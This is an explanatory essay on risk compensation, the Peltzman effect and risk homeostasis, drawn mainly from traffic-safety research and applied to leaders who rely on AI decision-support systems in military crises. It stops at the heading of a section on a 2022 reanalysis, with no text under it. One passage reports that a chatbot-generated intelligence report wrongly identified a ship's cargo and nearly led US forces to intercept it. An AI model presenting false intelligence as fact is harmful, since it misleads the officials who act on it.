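# Risk compensation and what it implies for leaders who rely on AI in crises

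## What is risk compensation, and how could it apply to AI in a crisis?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk once a safeguard has made an activity seem safer. A safeguard is any device, rule or system that should make an accident less likely or less harmful, such as a seat belt, a speed limit or a hotline between two capitals. In a lecture reviewing the research, James Hedlund said that people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. Most of that research concerns road traffic, and much of the dispute is about how much of the safety people use up. A smaller literature applies the idea to governments in a confrontation, where the safeguard may now be an artificial intelligence (AI) system that sorts intelligence, checks warnings or advises on what to do next.

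Better brakes are one of the oldest examples of risk compensation. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that more efficient brakes would not by themselves make driving safer (recounted in Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). The brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and drives faster or closer to the car in front, keeping only the same relative margin as before.

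Suppose a president is deciding whether to send warships through a strait that a rival state claims. Advisers have always warned that a collision or a misread radar track could start a war. This year the president's staff have an AI system that compares warnings from many sources and forecasts the rival's response, and the president believes it would catch a misunderstanding before anyone fired. The passage seems less dangerous than it did last year, so the president sends the ships.

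The same arithmetic applies to both decisions. A person takes a bold step when the gain is larger than the expected loss, which is the chance of disaster multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. If the gain is worth 3 units and the disaster would mean losing 100, a 5% chance of disaster makes the expected loss 5, so it makes sense to hold back. If the chance falls to 2%, the expected loss falls to 2, and the same step is worth taking. Vrolix notes that this is not irrational. In The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, Matthew Gentzel and Matthew Southey apply the point to heads of state, who want other things besides avoiding nuclear war and adjust their strategy to get more of them when the risk changes. Some governments already seem to think this way about their rivals. According to an article on nuclear strategy from the Center for Strategic and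 International Studies, China has opposed certain measures for reducing the risk of war because it sees them as guardrails for provocative behaviour.

### The terms, with one driver

Suppose a driver travels at 50 kilometres an hour with old brakes that slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs about 16 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). New brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second cut the distance to about 12 metres. If the driver responds by speeding up to 54 kilometres an hour, the distance rises to about 14 metres, which cancels half of the four-metre gain.

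That lost share is the offset. At about 58 kilometres an hour the car again needs 16 metres, and the offset is 100%. Above that speed the offset passes 100%, and the driver is worse off than with the old brakes. (Stopping distance is only a stand-in for safety here, since a crash at 58 is also harder than a crash at 50.)

When regulation requires the safeguard, for instance when a law obliges the manufacturer to fit the new brakes, economists call the driver's response the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who published a much-disputed study of American car safety rules in 1975. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman says his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response in particular cases. The theory requires only that drivers lose some of the safety they gained, and does not specify how much. As Vrolix stresses, they need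 not end up in more danger than before they had the safeguard.

Risk homeostasis is a much stronger theory than risk compensation, and it specifies how much of a safety gain people will offset. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people constantly compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match, as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. On this theory, a driver with better brakes keeps speeding up until the road feels as dangerous as it used to, so the brakes bring no lasting safety gain. Supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, but over the following year the accident rate returned to its earlier level. This could also have happened simply because people take care with anything unfamiliar and relax as they learn it.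 Critics add, as Vrolix reports, that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their accepted level of risk or how a researcher could measure it. An offset of 30% would support risk compensation but count against risk homeostasis, so risk compensation could still be right if Wilde's theory is wrong.

In moral hazard, by contrast, the driver speeds because an insurer will pay for the damage and cannot see how carefully they drive. This can happen even with the old brakes, because insurance shifts part of the cost of a crash to the insurer without making the road any safer.

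Overtrust means relying on a system more than its real performance warrants. Suppose the driver believes the new brakes slow the car by 10 metres per second every second, when the true figure is 8. Aiming to stop within the old 16 metres, the driver settles on about 65 kilometres an hour, but needs 20 metres to stop at that speed. A driver who speeds up because the brakes really do shorten stops is compensating and may still end up better off, whereas one who speeds up because of braking power the car doesn't have is overtrusting and can end up worse off without having wanted more danger. One person can do both at once, by using up a real improvement in braking and then speeding up further in the belief that the improvement is larger than it is.

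Researchers who study soldiers and computers usually write about automation bias, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes as the tendency of operators to over-rely on automation. People may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or act on bad advice because the machine gave it. A recent incident looks like the second kind of error. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that in the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China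 War* (Biddle, 2026). US forces prepared to intercept the ship, but called off the operation after officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026), so the details may change.

If the account is right, it is a case of overtrust without risk compensation. Nobody seems to have acted more boldly because a safeguard made that feel less risky. The AI gave people a false reason to act, and they believed it for a while. Much of the public worry about military AI concerns errors of this kind, which would matter even if risk compensation did not exist.

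### What counts as evidence

Seat belts and helmets are injury protection, which reduces the harm once an accident has happened. Brakes and warning lights are crash avoidance, which helps to prevent the accident. An AI system that double-checks a missile warning is a form of crash avoidance, while a bomb shelter is a form of injury protection. A finding about seat belts may therefore be weak evidence about AI, especially since drivers feel the effect of better brakes at every stop but may never feel a seat belt protect them.

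It also matters whether a study measures behaviour or deaths. Vrolix opens with the example of engineers showing that airbags cut the risk of injury in a crash by 25%. Suppose the death rate then falls by only 15%. If changed behaviour were the whole explanation, the missing 10 points would be an offset of 40%. But the engineers may have overestimated the benefit, or traffic may have grown. Unless a study of total deaths accounts well for such factors, it can miss a change in behaviour or indicate one that didn't happen. A study of behaviour can show that drivers go faster, but this doesn't establish that more people die, because faster driving in a safer car can still result in fewer deaths. The people who die may also not be the ones the safeguard protects, since a belted driver who speeds is a danger to pedestrians.

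Researchers can't measure risk compensation in wars between nuclear powers by counting deaths. The CSIS article on nuclear strategy points out that a 2% yearly chance of nuclear war and a 0.1% chance could look identical in the historical record, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The record might not show whether a safeguard had cut the danger by a factor of twenty, or whether riskier behaviour had cancelled the benefit. Evidence about leaders therefore has to come mostly from what they do in confrontations, from experiments and from theory.

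### What AI does in a crisis

The systems are mostly decision-support systems, which gather information, make forecasts or recommend options but leave the decision to a person. The best documented is the US military's Maven Smart System, built on software from the data company Palantir. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war in February 2026, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Kahn and colleagues also list Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used to recommend targets in Gaza, and Delta, which Ukraine uses to combine battlefield data.

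Sorting intelligence is the most mature use. In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models pick out possible targets in drone and satellite images, and analysts check the labels. The same software also recommends options, such as which aircraft or missiles could best hit a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it also proposed routes of attack and munitions to the units that carried out the strikes.

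Using AI to forecast an opponent's reaction is newer. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of the Maven programme at the US satellite intelligence agency, has said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and work out courses of action. There is less evidence that political leaders use them this way. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) still listed predicting adversary moves for strategic decisions as a possible future use of such models.

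American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how these systems process and verify that information. But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that AI would speed up an escalation spiral.

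The known systems mostly help commanders find and hit targets, which makes the Iran war an awkward test of risk compensation. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the US administration went into the war with unprecedented faith in automated systems. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This is a belief that AI will help win a war, which may well make leaders bolder because they expect to gain more, as they would with any better weapon. Risk compensation instead requires a belief that AI will stop a confrontation from getting out of hand.

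### The claim in three links

The argument that AI could make leaders bolder in this way has three links, and it fails if any one of them breaks:

1. Leaders believe that AI lowers the chance of inadvertent escalation, in which a confrontation grows into a larger war that neither side chose.
2. Because they believe this, they act more boldly, by entering more confrontations or by pushing harder in each.
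3. The added boldness uses up some or all of the safety that the AI provides.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government enters five serious confrontations in a decade, each with a 2% chance of running out of control. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. An AI system that halves the danger of each confrontation lowers that to about 5% if the government still enters only five. If it enters seven or eight, roughly half the benefit is lost, and at ten the decade is as dangerous as it was without the AI. Leaders could therefore become noticeably bolder and the world could still be safer, so evidence of boldness alone does not show that the AI has increased the danger. But if the system does nothing, and leaders double their confrontations because they trust it, the chance of disaster rises to about 18%.

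There is little direct evidence that leaders hold the belief. When Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised the military's AI tools in March 2026, he talked about making smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react, which is again about winning.

The early signs conflict on whether such a belief would lead to bolder acts. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that some new technologies will make decision-makers overconfident and so more likely to take risks in a crisis. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, writing in The Insider, similarly reports that players in her wargames routinely overestimated what offensive cyber weapons could do, which made them more likely to strike first at nuclear arsenals. This result shows that misplaced faith in a technology can embolden people, but cyber weapons are not safeguards,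 so it leaves open whether faith in a protective technology does the same.

According to the VCU Wilder School, the researcher Christopher Whyte got a rather different result from two large simulations with military and policy professionals. Participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI had the authority to decide. When it served only as a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in crises without AI. Neither arrangement seems to have made them bolder. But in the scenario, officials met an unfamiliar system in the middle of a crisis. A leader who had relied on the same system through several earlier confrontations might treat it differently.

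## When would people use up a safeguard by taking more risk?

In economic terms, a driver uses up part of a safeguard for the same reason that a shopper buys more of something when its price falls. Keeler's *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993) recounts that Lester Lave and W. E. Weber raised the idea in 1970 and Peltzman worked it out more fully. Lave and Weber were comparing the costs and benefits of the safety features on 1968 cars. According to Vrolix, they noticed that drivers could give up some of the added safety to arrive sooner. Peltzman then modelled a driver who wants both safety and "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. More intensity means less safety, but a safeguard reduces the danger that extra intensity adds, so the driver may choose more of it. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman argued that estimates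 of the lives a safeguard could save might therefore be too high.

### The price of speed

Suppose a driver has 30 kilometres to travel, and every extra 5 kilometres an hour raises the risk of death by a fifth. At 60 kilometres an hour the trip takes 30 minutes, and the driver dislikes the danger about as much as losing another 15 minutes. Speeding up to 65 would save 2.3 minutes, but the extra danger would be as bad to the driver as losing 3 minutes (a fifth of 15), so the driver stays at 60.

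The car then gets a safeguard that cuts the risk by 40% at every speed. The danger at 60 is now equivalent to 9 minutes. Going up to 65 adds only 1.8 minutes of danger and still saves 2.3 minutes of travel, so the driver speeds up. Going on to 70 would save 2.0 minutes but add nearly 2.2, so the driver stops at 65, where the danger is equivalent to 10.8 minutes. That is less than the original 15, but more than the 9 that an engineer would have predicted.

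Drivers can use up extra safety in ways other than driving faster. Vrolix lists examples from later work on Peltzman's model, including driving in dangerous weather, driving tired or drunk, and letting teenagers drive. A study that measured only speed would miss these. Drivers also differ in what they want, so some may respond strongly and others not at all.

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, doubted that drivers weigh minutes against danger in this way. People leaving work wait for a lift that is slower than the stairs and then stroll to their cars, so it seems odd that they would risk death to save a few seconds once they start driving. A study in Kuwait one August found that 30% of car occupants were just driving around in air-conditioned cars to keep cool. Evans also objected to the term "risk compensation" because it assumes a motive that researchers have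 not observed. For example, American drivers slowed down in November 1973 to save fuel, not because the roads had become more dangerous.

These examples are strong evidence against models in which drivers only want to save time, but weaker evidence against Peltzman's, because driving intensity includes pleasure and excitement as well as speed. However, the more motives the term covers, the harder it is to predict how much driving intensity a driver will choose.

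### How large a response cancels the benefit

If a safeguard cuts risk by a fraction s, and changed behaviour then raises it by a fraction r, the remaining risk is (1 − s)(1 + r) times the original. For the driver above, s is 0.4 and r is 0.2, so the remaining risk is 0.6 × 1.2, or 0.72. Risk has fallen by 28% when it should have fallen by 40%. The missing 12 points are r(1 − s), and dividing them by the expected benefit gives the offset:

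offset = r(1 − s) / s

Here the offset is 0.12 / 0.4, or 30%. Evans uses an equivalent measure, f, where the actual change in safety is (1 + f) times the change engineers expect. The offset is −f, so a 30% offset means f is −0.3.

Evans and a colleague measured how large the offset can be for a single manoeuvre. Drivers waited in a stationary car on a private road and judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could restrict the acceleration of the drivers' car. Full acceleration gave the drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the gain. Swedish drivers with studded tyres also offset part of their gain, taking a curve faster than drivers on ordinary tyres but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip. Both studies measured safety margins, so neither shows what happened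 to the number of accidents.

The extra risk people take can also more than cancel out a safeguard's benefit. One study followed 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones for five years. People were about twice as likely to be hit by a car when crossing at the painted ones. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel secure although drivers were no more careful. If so, this is mostly a case of overtrust, since the pedestrians were relying on protection they did not have.

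Riskier behaviour fully cancels a safeguard when r = s/(1 − s), where s is the fraction by which the safeguard cuts risk and r is the fraction by which the behaviour raises it. If a safeguard cuts risk by 40%, behaviour must raise the risk by 67% to cancel it. If it cuts risk by 90%, behaviour must make the activity ten times as dangerous. Someone who doubled their risk behind the 90% safeguard would lose only about 11% of its benefit.

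Very good safeguards may be easier to defeat than this seems to suggest, for two reasons. First, the formula applies to one group of people at a time. A driver's seat belt does nothing for a pedestrian, so for the pedestrian s is zero and any rise in risk is a pure loss. Second, the formula takes r as given, but a better safeguard may give people a reason to choose a larger r.

### When more safety leads to more disasters

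In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a model in which the decision-maker chooses how bold to be. His running example is a company deciding how powerful an AI system to release, but the same mathematics would apply to a government deciding how hard to press a rival.

Call the level of boldness C and the level of safety S. The chance of avoiding disaster is

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. With no boldness, P is 1 and disaster is impossible. More boldness lowers P, and more safety slows the decline. A disaster is worth zero to the decision-maker, and avoiding one is worth C + k, where k is the value of a quiet life with no boldness at all. The expected payoff is therefore (C + k)P.

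Each small unit of added boldness raises C + k by a fraction 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction 1/S. Becoming bolder is worthwhile as long as the first fraction is larger. The two are equal when C = S − k, which is the best choice if S is greater than k. If S is smaller than k, the best choice is no boldness.

Suppose first that k is 0, so a quiet life is no better than a disaster. The decision-maker then sets C equal to S, so doubling the safety doubles the boldness. P stays at 1/e, or about 37%, however large S becomes, so the offset is exactly 100%.

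Most people prefer a quiet life to a disaster, so k is positive, which makes the result worse. The table shows the case where k is 1, first with no limit on boldness and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety (S) | Boldness chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Boldness chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
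| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

When S is 1, boldness is too dangerous to be worth trying, so the chance of disaster is zero. When S rises to 2, some boldness becomes worthwhile, and the chance of disaster rises to 39%. Doubling S again to 4 would lower that chance to 22% if boldness stayed the same, but the decision-maker becomes bolder and it rises to 53%, an offset of about 178%. Becoming bolder isn't a mistake by the decision-maker's own standards, because the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, even though disaster becomes more likely.

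Aircraft show both halves of this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total than there are today. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight, because there was little left to gain from flying more boldly. Even a pilot who ignored danger entirely could save the passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money.

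The last two columns of the table show the effect of such a limit. Once boldness reaches 3, more boldness brings no benefit, so additional safety can only raise the chance of survival. (A fixed limit is a simplification, because in most activities the benefit would taper off gradually.) For the same reason, Trammell expects compensation to be stronger in motor racing, where slightly more speed can win, than on ordinary roads. Heroin use is also far from its limit. Many people who might enjoy heroin avoid it because it is so dangerous. Trammell thinks that if it became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would eventually be more popular than alcohol and would kill more people than alcohol does now.

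A safeguard's effect on a government therefore depends largely on how much the fear of war is holding that government back. If a government badly wants a disputed territory and only the danger stops it from taking bolder steps, a safeguard could make disaster more likely. A government with little to gain from pressing harder will probably keep most of the added safety.

Overtrust makes things worse in this model. Suppose S is really 1 but the decision-maker believes it is 2. The right choice would be to do nothing, which carries no risk, but the decision-maker sets C at 1, expecting a 61% chance of survival when the real chance is 37%.

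The model shows that an offset above 100% can occur even when everyone is rational, contrary to a common assumption. It doesn't show that such offsets are common, because the numbers depend on the particular formula for survival and Trammell doesn't estimate the effect in any real field. Trammell guesses that compensation is usually partial, because most activities have limits like those of flying and because people take time to respond. The model also has only one decision-maker, so it leaves out how a rival state might react to greater boldness.

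### Risk homeostasis and the problem of testing it

In Trammell's model, the chance of survival stays constant only when k is 0. Wilde thought something like this was the general rule. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he concluded that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's accepted or "target" level of risk.

Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor write in *Risk homeostasis theory* that the level of risk people aim for depends on the benefits and drawbacks of behaving cautiously and of behaving dangerously. If a road becomes safer and these stay the same, people may return to the old level of risk by driving differently, switching to another form of transport, or making journeys they would otherwise have avoided. This can take months or years, because people judge danger partly by the accidents that happen around them.

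Only measures that change the target can make people safer in the long run, and Vrolix lists the four that Wilde proposed. Governments can reward safe behaviour, reward drivers who have not crashed, punish unsafe behaviour, or punish drivers for crashing.

Without a way to measure the target, the theory is hard to prove wrong. *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) describes this objection, which the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik raised in 2004. If the number of accidents stays the same after a safety measure, that fits the theory because the target has not changed, but a fall also fits because the target must somehow have changed. To test the theory, a researcher would have to measure the target before and after the safety measure was introduced, without using the accident figures.

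Hoyes and colleagues tried to test the theory in a driving simulator. Seventy people each drove under two conditions. The cars ahead moved at 20 to 30 miles an hour in one and at 30 to 40 in the other, which left less time to overtake safely. The drivers made fewer risky overtakes and hit fewer vehicles in the faster traffic, even though it was supposed to be more dangerous. Hoyes and colleagues treat this as strong support for risk homeostasis.

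It is better evidence for compensation in general. If people were returning to a fixed level of risk, collisions should have been about the same in both conditions, but they fell. Hoyes and colleagues reply that people may overreact at first, but they admit that the theory allows the first response to be too small, exactly right or too large, so "any finding could have been reconciled" with it. The second condition also may not have been more dangerous, since drivers have less reason to overtake a car that is already going faster. Hoyes and colleagues reject this objection, partly because two people in a pilot study said that the second condition felt more hazardous.

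If the theory means that actual risk stays constant, the evidence against it is strong. Evans points out that deaths per mile travelled in the United States were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and that some rural roads had over nine times the death rate of urban motorways. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour rather than per mile, but Evans argues that no reasonable conversion would bring these differences close to zero. A supporter could reply that Americans' target risk fell greatly during the century and that rural and urban drivers have different targets, but without a separate measure of the target, this only restates the accident figures.

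In a weaker version of the theory, only the feeling of risk stays constant. Evans concedes that a belted driver on a modern motorway might feel about as safe as a driver on a country road did in 1920. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial* also treats risk homeostasis as a claim about what people perceive, and tests it separately from the claim that people wearing masks stand closer together. This version is easier to defend but much less troubling for anyone who designs safeguards, because people could feel as much danger as before and still be ten times less likely to die.

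### Hedlund's four conditions

In 2000 Hedlund proposed that people are unlikely to take more risk in response to a safeguard unless they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. Vrolix and Masliah both summarise these four conditions.

The first condition is that people notice the safeguard. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* observes that better brakes encourage people to drive faster, but a shatterproof windscreen does not. Evans knew of no case in which road users had responded measurably to a safety change that was invisible to them. Steel beams inside car doors are one such change, because few drivers know whether their car has them. Likewise, an AI program that removes errors from radar data could make war less likely in a crisis without making a president bolder, if the president never hears about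 it. A forecast that arrives on the president's desk every morning is much easier to notice.

A safeguard leads people to take more risk only if they notice it and it affects how they act or feel. It may make a task physically easier, as better brakes do, or make a person feel safer. This is one reason researchers expect more compensation for brakes, which drivers feel at every stop, than for airbags. Evans adds that people respond more to the chance of something unpleasant than to how bad it would be, so the prospect of a 20-dollar fine slows traffic more than the small chance of death does. But this may hold only while the danger seems remote, since Evans thinks anyone would drive carefully in a car packed with dynamite that would explode at the slightest impact.

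The third condition is that people have a reason to change their behavior. A driver who is already going as fast as they want has no reason to speed up when they get better brakes, just as the airline pilot has little reason to be bolder. Elvik suggests looking at what people did before the safeguard arrived. Drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will probably speed up when it is widened, but drivers who never slowed down have no caution to give up. Researchers could likewise look for cases in which fear of a misunderstanding stopped leaders from doing something they wanted to do.

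Finally, people must be free to act on the change. Drivers have a lot of freedom because the police enforce most traffic laws loosely. Where someone else controls behaviour tightly, a safeguard can keep its full effect even if people would like to use it up. A train driver with better brakes can't go faster if the signalling system holds the train to a fixed speed. A president who needs the consent of a legislature or an ally to send warships is somewhere in between, because the safeguard would have to make that legislature or ally bolder too.

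## Did seat belts make drivers more dangerous?

Seat belts were the first large test of risk compensation, and researchers have argued about the result for fifty years. The United States issued its first car safety regulations in 1966. According to Econlib, they required seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a padded instrument panel, and a dual braking system, which keeps some braking power if one circuit fails. All of these except the brakes are there to reduce injuries in a crash rather than to prevent one.

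Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment, so it should have prevented 20 of every 120 deaths, or about 17%. By the offset formula, drivers would cancel the whole benefit if they made driving 20% more dangerous.

### Peltzman's study

Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. Streff (1986) describes the method in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965, before the rules, to fit an equation relating the death rate to driving speed, alcohol consumption, the amount of driving by young people, income per head, the cost of medical care and car repairs, and a time trend. He then put the figures for 1966 to 1972 into the same equation. If fewer people died than the equation predicted, he credited the difference to the rules.

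Overall, the number of deaths was almost the same as the equation predicted. Fewer car occupants died than predicted, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents. Econlib adds that motorcyclist deaths also rose. Peltzman was most confident in his conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which means the offset was roughly 100%.

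Peltzman's own evidence was mixed. According to the abstract, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, deaths shifted from occupants to pedestrians in the data over time but not in the comparison between places. Streff thought the most convincing sign of greater risk-taking was that cars with the new equipment had more than their share of accidents. But these cars were also newer, and their owners may have driven them more.

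Even if riskier driving cancelled out all the safety gains, the rules would still have some value to drivers. David Henderson, the economist who wrote the Econlib article, heard Peltzman present the work and objected that driving more intensely benefits drivers by saving them time. Peltzman was asking only whether the rules had reduced deaths and injuries as intended.

### The attack on the equation

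The whole study depends on its prediction for 1966 to 1972, which critics attacked first. In an exchange published as Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, H. C. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Joksch also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that the results over time were inconsistent with the results between places. The study's conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents.

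The instability could arise because Peltzman estimated the separate effects of six variables from only 19 annual observations, covering 1947 to 1965. Some of those variables, such as income and the time trend, rose together for most of the period. An equation can then fit the past equally well whether it assigns the effect to income or to the passage of time, but the two versions can give quite different forecasts once income and time stop moving together. The expected benefit was only 17%, so a modest error in the forecast could hide all of it.

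Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman grouped the deaths, because more motorcyclists will die if more people take up motorcycling, however car drivers behave. After allowing for the numbers of cars and motorcycles involved, and removing variables he considered poor proxies, Robertson found that the rules had reduced occupant deaths without affecting pedestrian deaths.

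Peltzman replied to Joksch in the same issue of the journal, but he now defends his study's question more than its calculation. He told Chicago Booth Review that the study was "a primitive piece of work" and that if an undergraduate handed it in today, he would ask the student to redo it.

Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used data over time, as Peltzman had, and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. These results are consistent with drivers offsetting part of the safety benefit, but they make it hard to maintain that drivers offset all of it.

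The stronger claim is still taught. LibreTexts notes that American deaths per mile fell by about 30% between 1994 and 2017, and argues that they should have fallen much further because cars became so much safer. This argument has the same weakness as the 1975 study: it needs a good estimate of how many people would have died if drivers had not changed their behavior. Other things changed too, and the textbook itself mentions that people suspect phones of causing some recent deaths.

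### Why researchers count dead pedestrians

The number of drivers killed depends both on how well seat belts protect them in a crash and on any extra crashes that belts cause by encouraging riskier driving. Belts can affect pedestrians and cyclists only by changing how people drive. Cohen and Einav explain in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* that the theory of risk compensation therefore predicts more pedestrian and cyclist deaths when more people in cars buckle up.

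Deaths are much harder to miss than crashes. Police never hear about many minor crashes, and whether they attend one can depend on the region and the time of day.

The pedestrian test also has limits. It can miss drivers who speed up only on motorways, because they endanger other motorists but hardly any pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths also depend on how much people walk, and Cohen and Einav had no state-level figures on walking. Still, a clear rise in pedestrian deaths would be difficult to explain by what a belt does in a crash, so most of the later argument has been about these deaths.

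### Britain's law of 1983

On 31 January 1983, Britain began requiring seat belts in the front seats of cars and light vans, initially for a three-year trial. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* compared monthly casualties after the law with figures going back to 1979, allowing for trends, seasons and traffic. Casualties among drivers and front-seat passengers clearly fell. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* reported that deaths fell about as much as expected and that the changes among other road users were within normal variation.

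In May 1985 the transport minister told Parliament that she had asked two independent statisticians, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, to assess all the evidence, including any effects on cyclists and pedestrians (Hansard, 1985). Harvey and Durbin's *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* used a structural time series model, which splits monthly casualties into a trend and a seasonal pattern, both of which can change over time. The model then estimates how much the figures shifted when the law began. Cohen and Einav list this study among those that found a statistically significant rise in deaths among people outside cars.

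This is some of the best evidence for Peltzman's side, but it comes from one country and one date. The same Act of Parliament also brought in evidential breath tests, heavier penalties for drink-driving and new licensing rules for learner motorcyclists in early 1983, according to a report by TRL, Britain's Transport Research Laboratory. These changes don't easily account for the result. Less drunk driving should have saved pedestrians, so the breath tests might even have hidden some of the harm from belts. But a model of this kind cannot separate the effect of the belt law from that of anything else that changed that winter.

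The geographer John Adams has argued against the seat belt law for decades. In *Seat belts*, he writes in open letters to PACTS, a British road safety group, that it is nonsense to claim that belts have saved 60,000 lives since the law. Part of the dispute is over what to count, since the law can't be credited with saving someone who would have worn a belt anyway, even if the belt may have saved them.

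Adams also accuses PACTS of accepting any measure that kills pedestrians and cyclists, as long as it saves a larger number of motorists. This objection would stand even if the law saved many lives overall, because pedestrians and cyclists would bear the extra danger without sharing the benefit.

### Fifty states, many dates

America offered a better test because its states passed belt laws at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed. If pedestrian deaths rise after each law but not in states that have yet to pass one, a coincidence like Britain's breath tests is a much less likely explanation.

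*Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States* (Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan, 1988) compared deaths in front seats, which the laws covered, with deaths in rear seats and outside cars. Front-seat deaths fell. However, the comparison treats people outside the car as unaffected by the laws. If belted drivers had killed more pedestrians, it would have made belts look better than they were.

In 1991 the economists William Evans and John Graham used data from 1984 to 1987 to test whether state seat belt laws had harmed people outside cars, and found a significant increase in deaths among them. Another study that year found that New Jersey had fewer deaths per accident after its belt law but more accidents, as Peltzman's theory also predicts.

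Cohen and Einav (2003) thought such studies had overlooked how much the laws changed belt use. A law can make drivers feel safer only if it gets them to wear belts, and the laws' effect varied greatly between states. Cohen and Einav collected figures on belt use, mostly from observers at junctions, and combined them with figures on traffic deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

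A simple comparison of these figures seems to support Peltzman. Where more people wore belts, more people died, both inside and outside cars. But people may wear belts *because* the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav dealt with this in two steps. They first compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as bad weather. Then they used only the part of belt use that the laws could explain, since legislators seemed to have passed the laws when politics allowed and not when deaths were rising. (Statisticians call this an instrumental variable.)

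After these corrections, belts clearly saved people in cars. Each additional percentage point of belt use prevented about 136 deaths a year. Belt use had no statistically detectable effect on people outside cars, or on the number of accidents in the 17 states with usable data.

On the same scale, Cohen and Einav's main estimate is about 18 extra deaths outside cars for each percentage point. The 95% range runs from about 18 fewer deaths to 55 more, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their alternative version, which uses logarithms, suggests a slight fall. Even 55 extra deaths would be well below the 136 needed for a full offset, so the data rule out anything close to one, though belts may still have caused some pedestrian deaths.

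Cohen and Einav also related deaths directly to the laws instead of to belt use. In this analysis, deaths among people outside cars rose by 8 or 9% in states that adopted primary enforcement, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Cohen and Einav could not explain the rise, which appeared only in the logarithmic version of the analysis, and they suspected some other cause.

### The 2022 reanalysis

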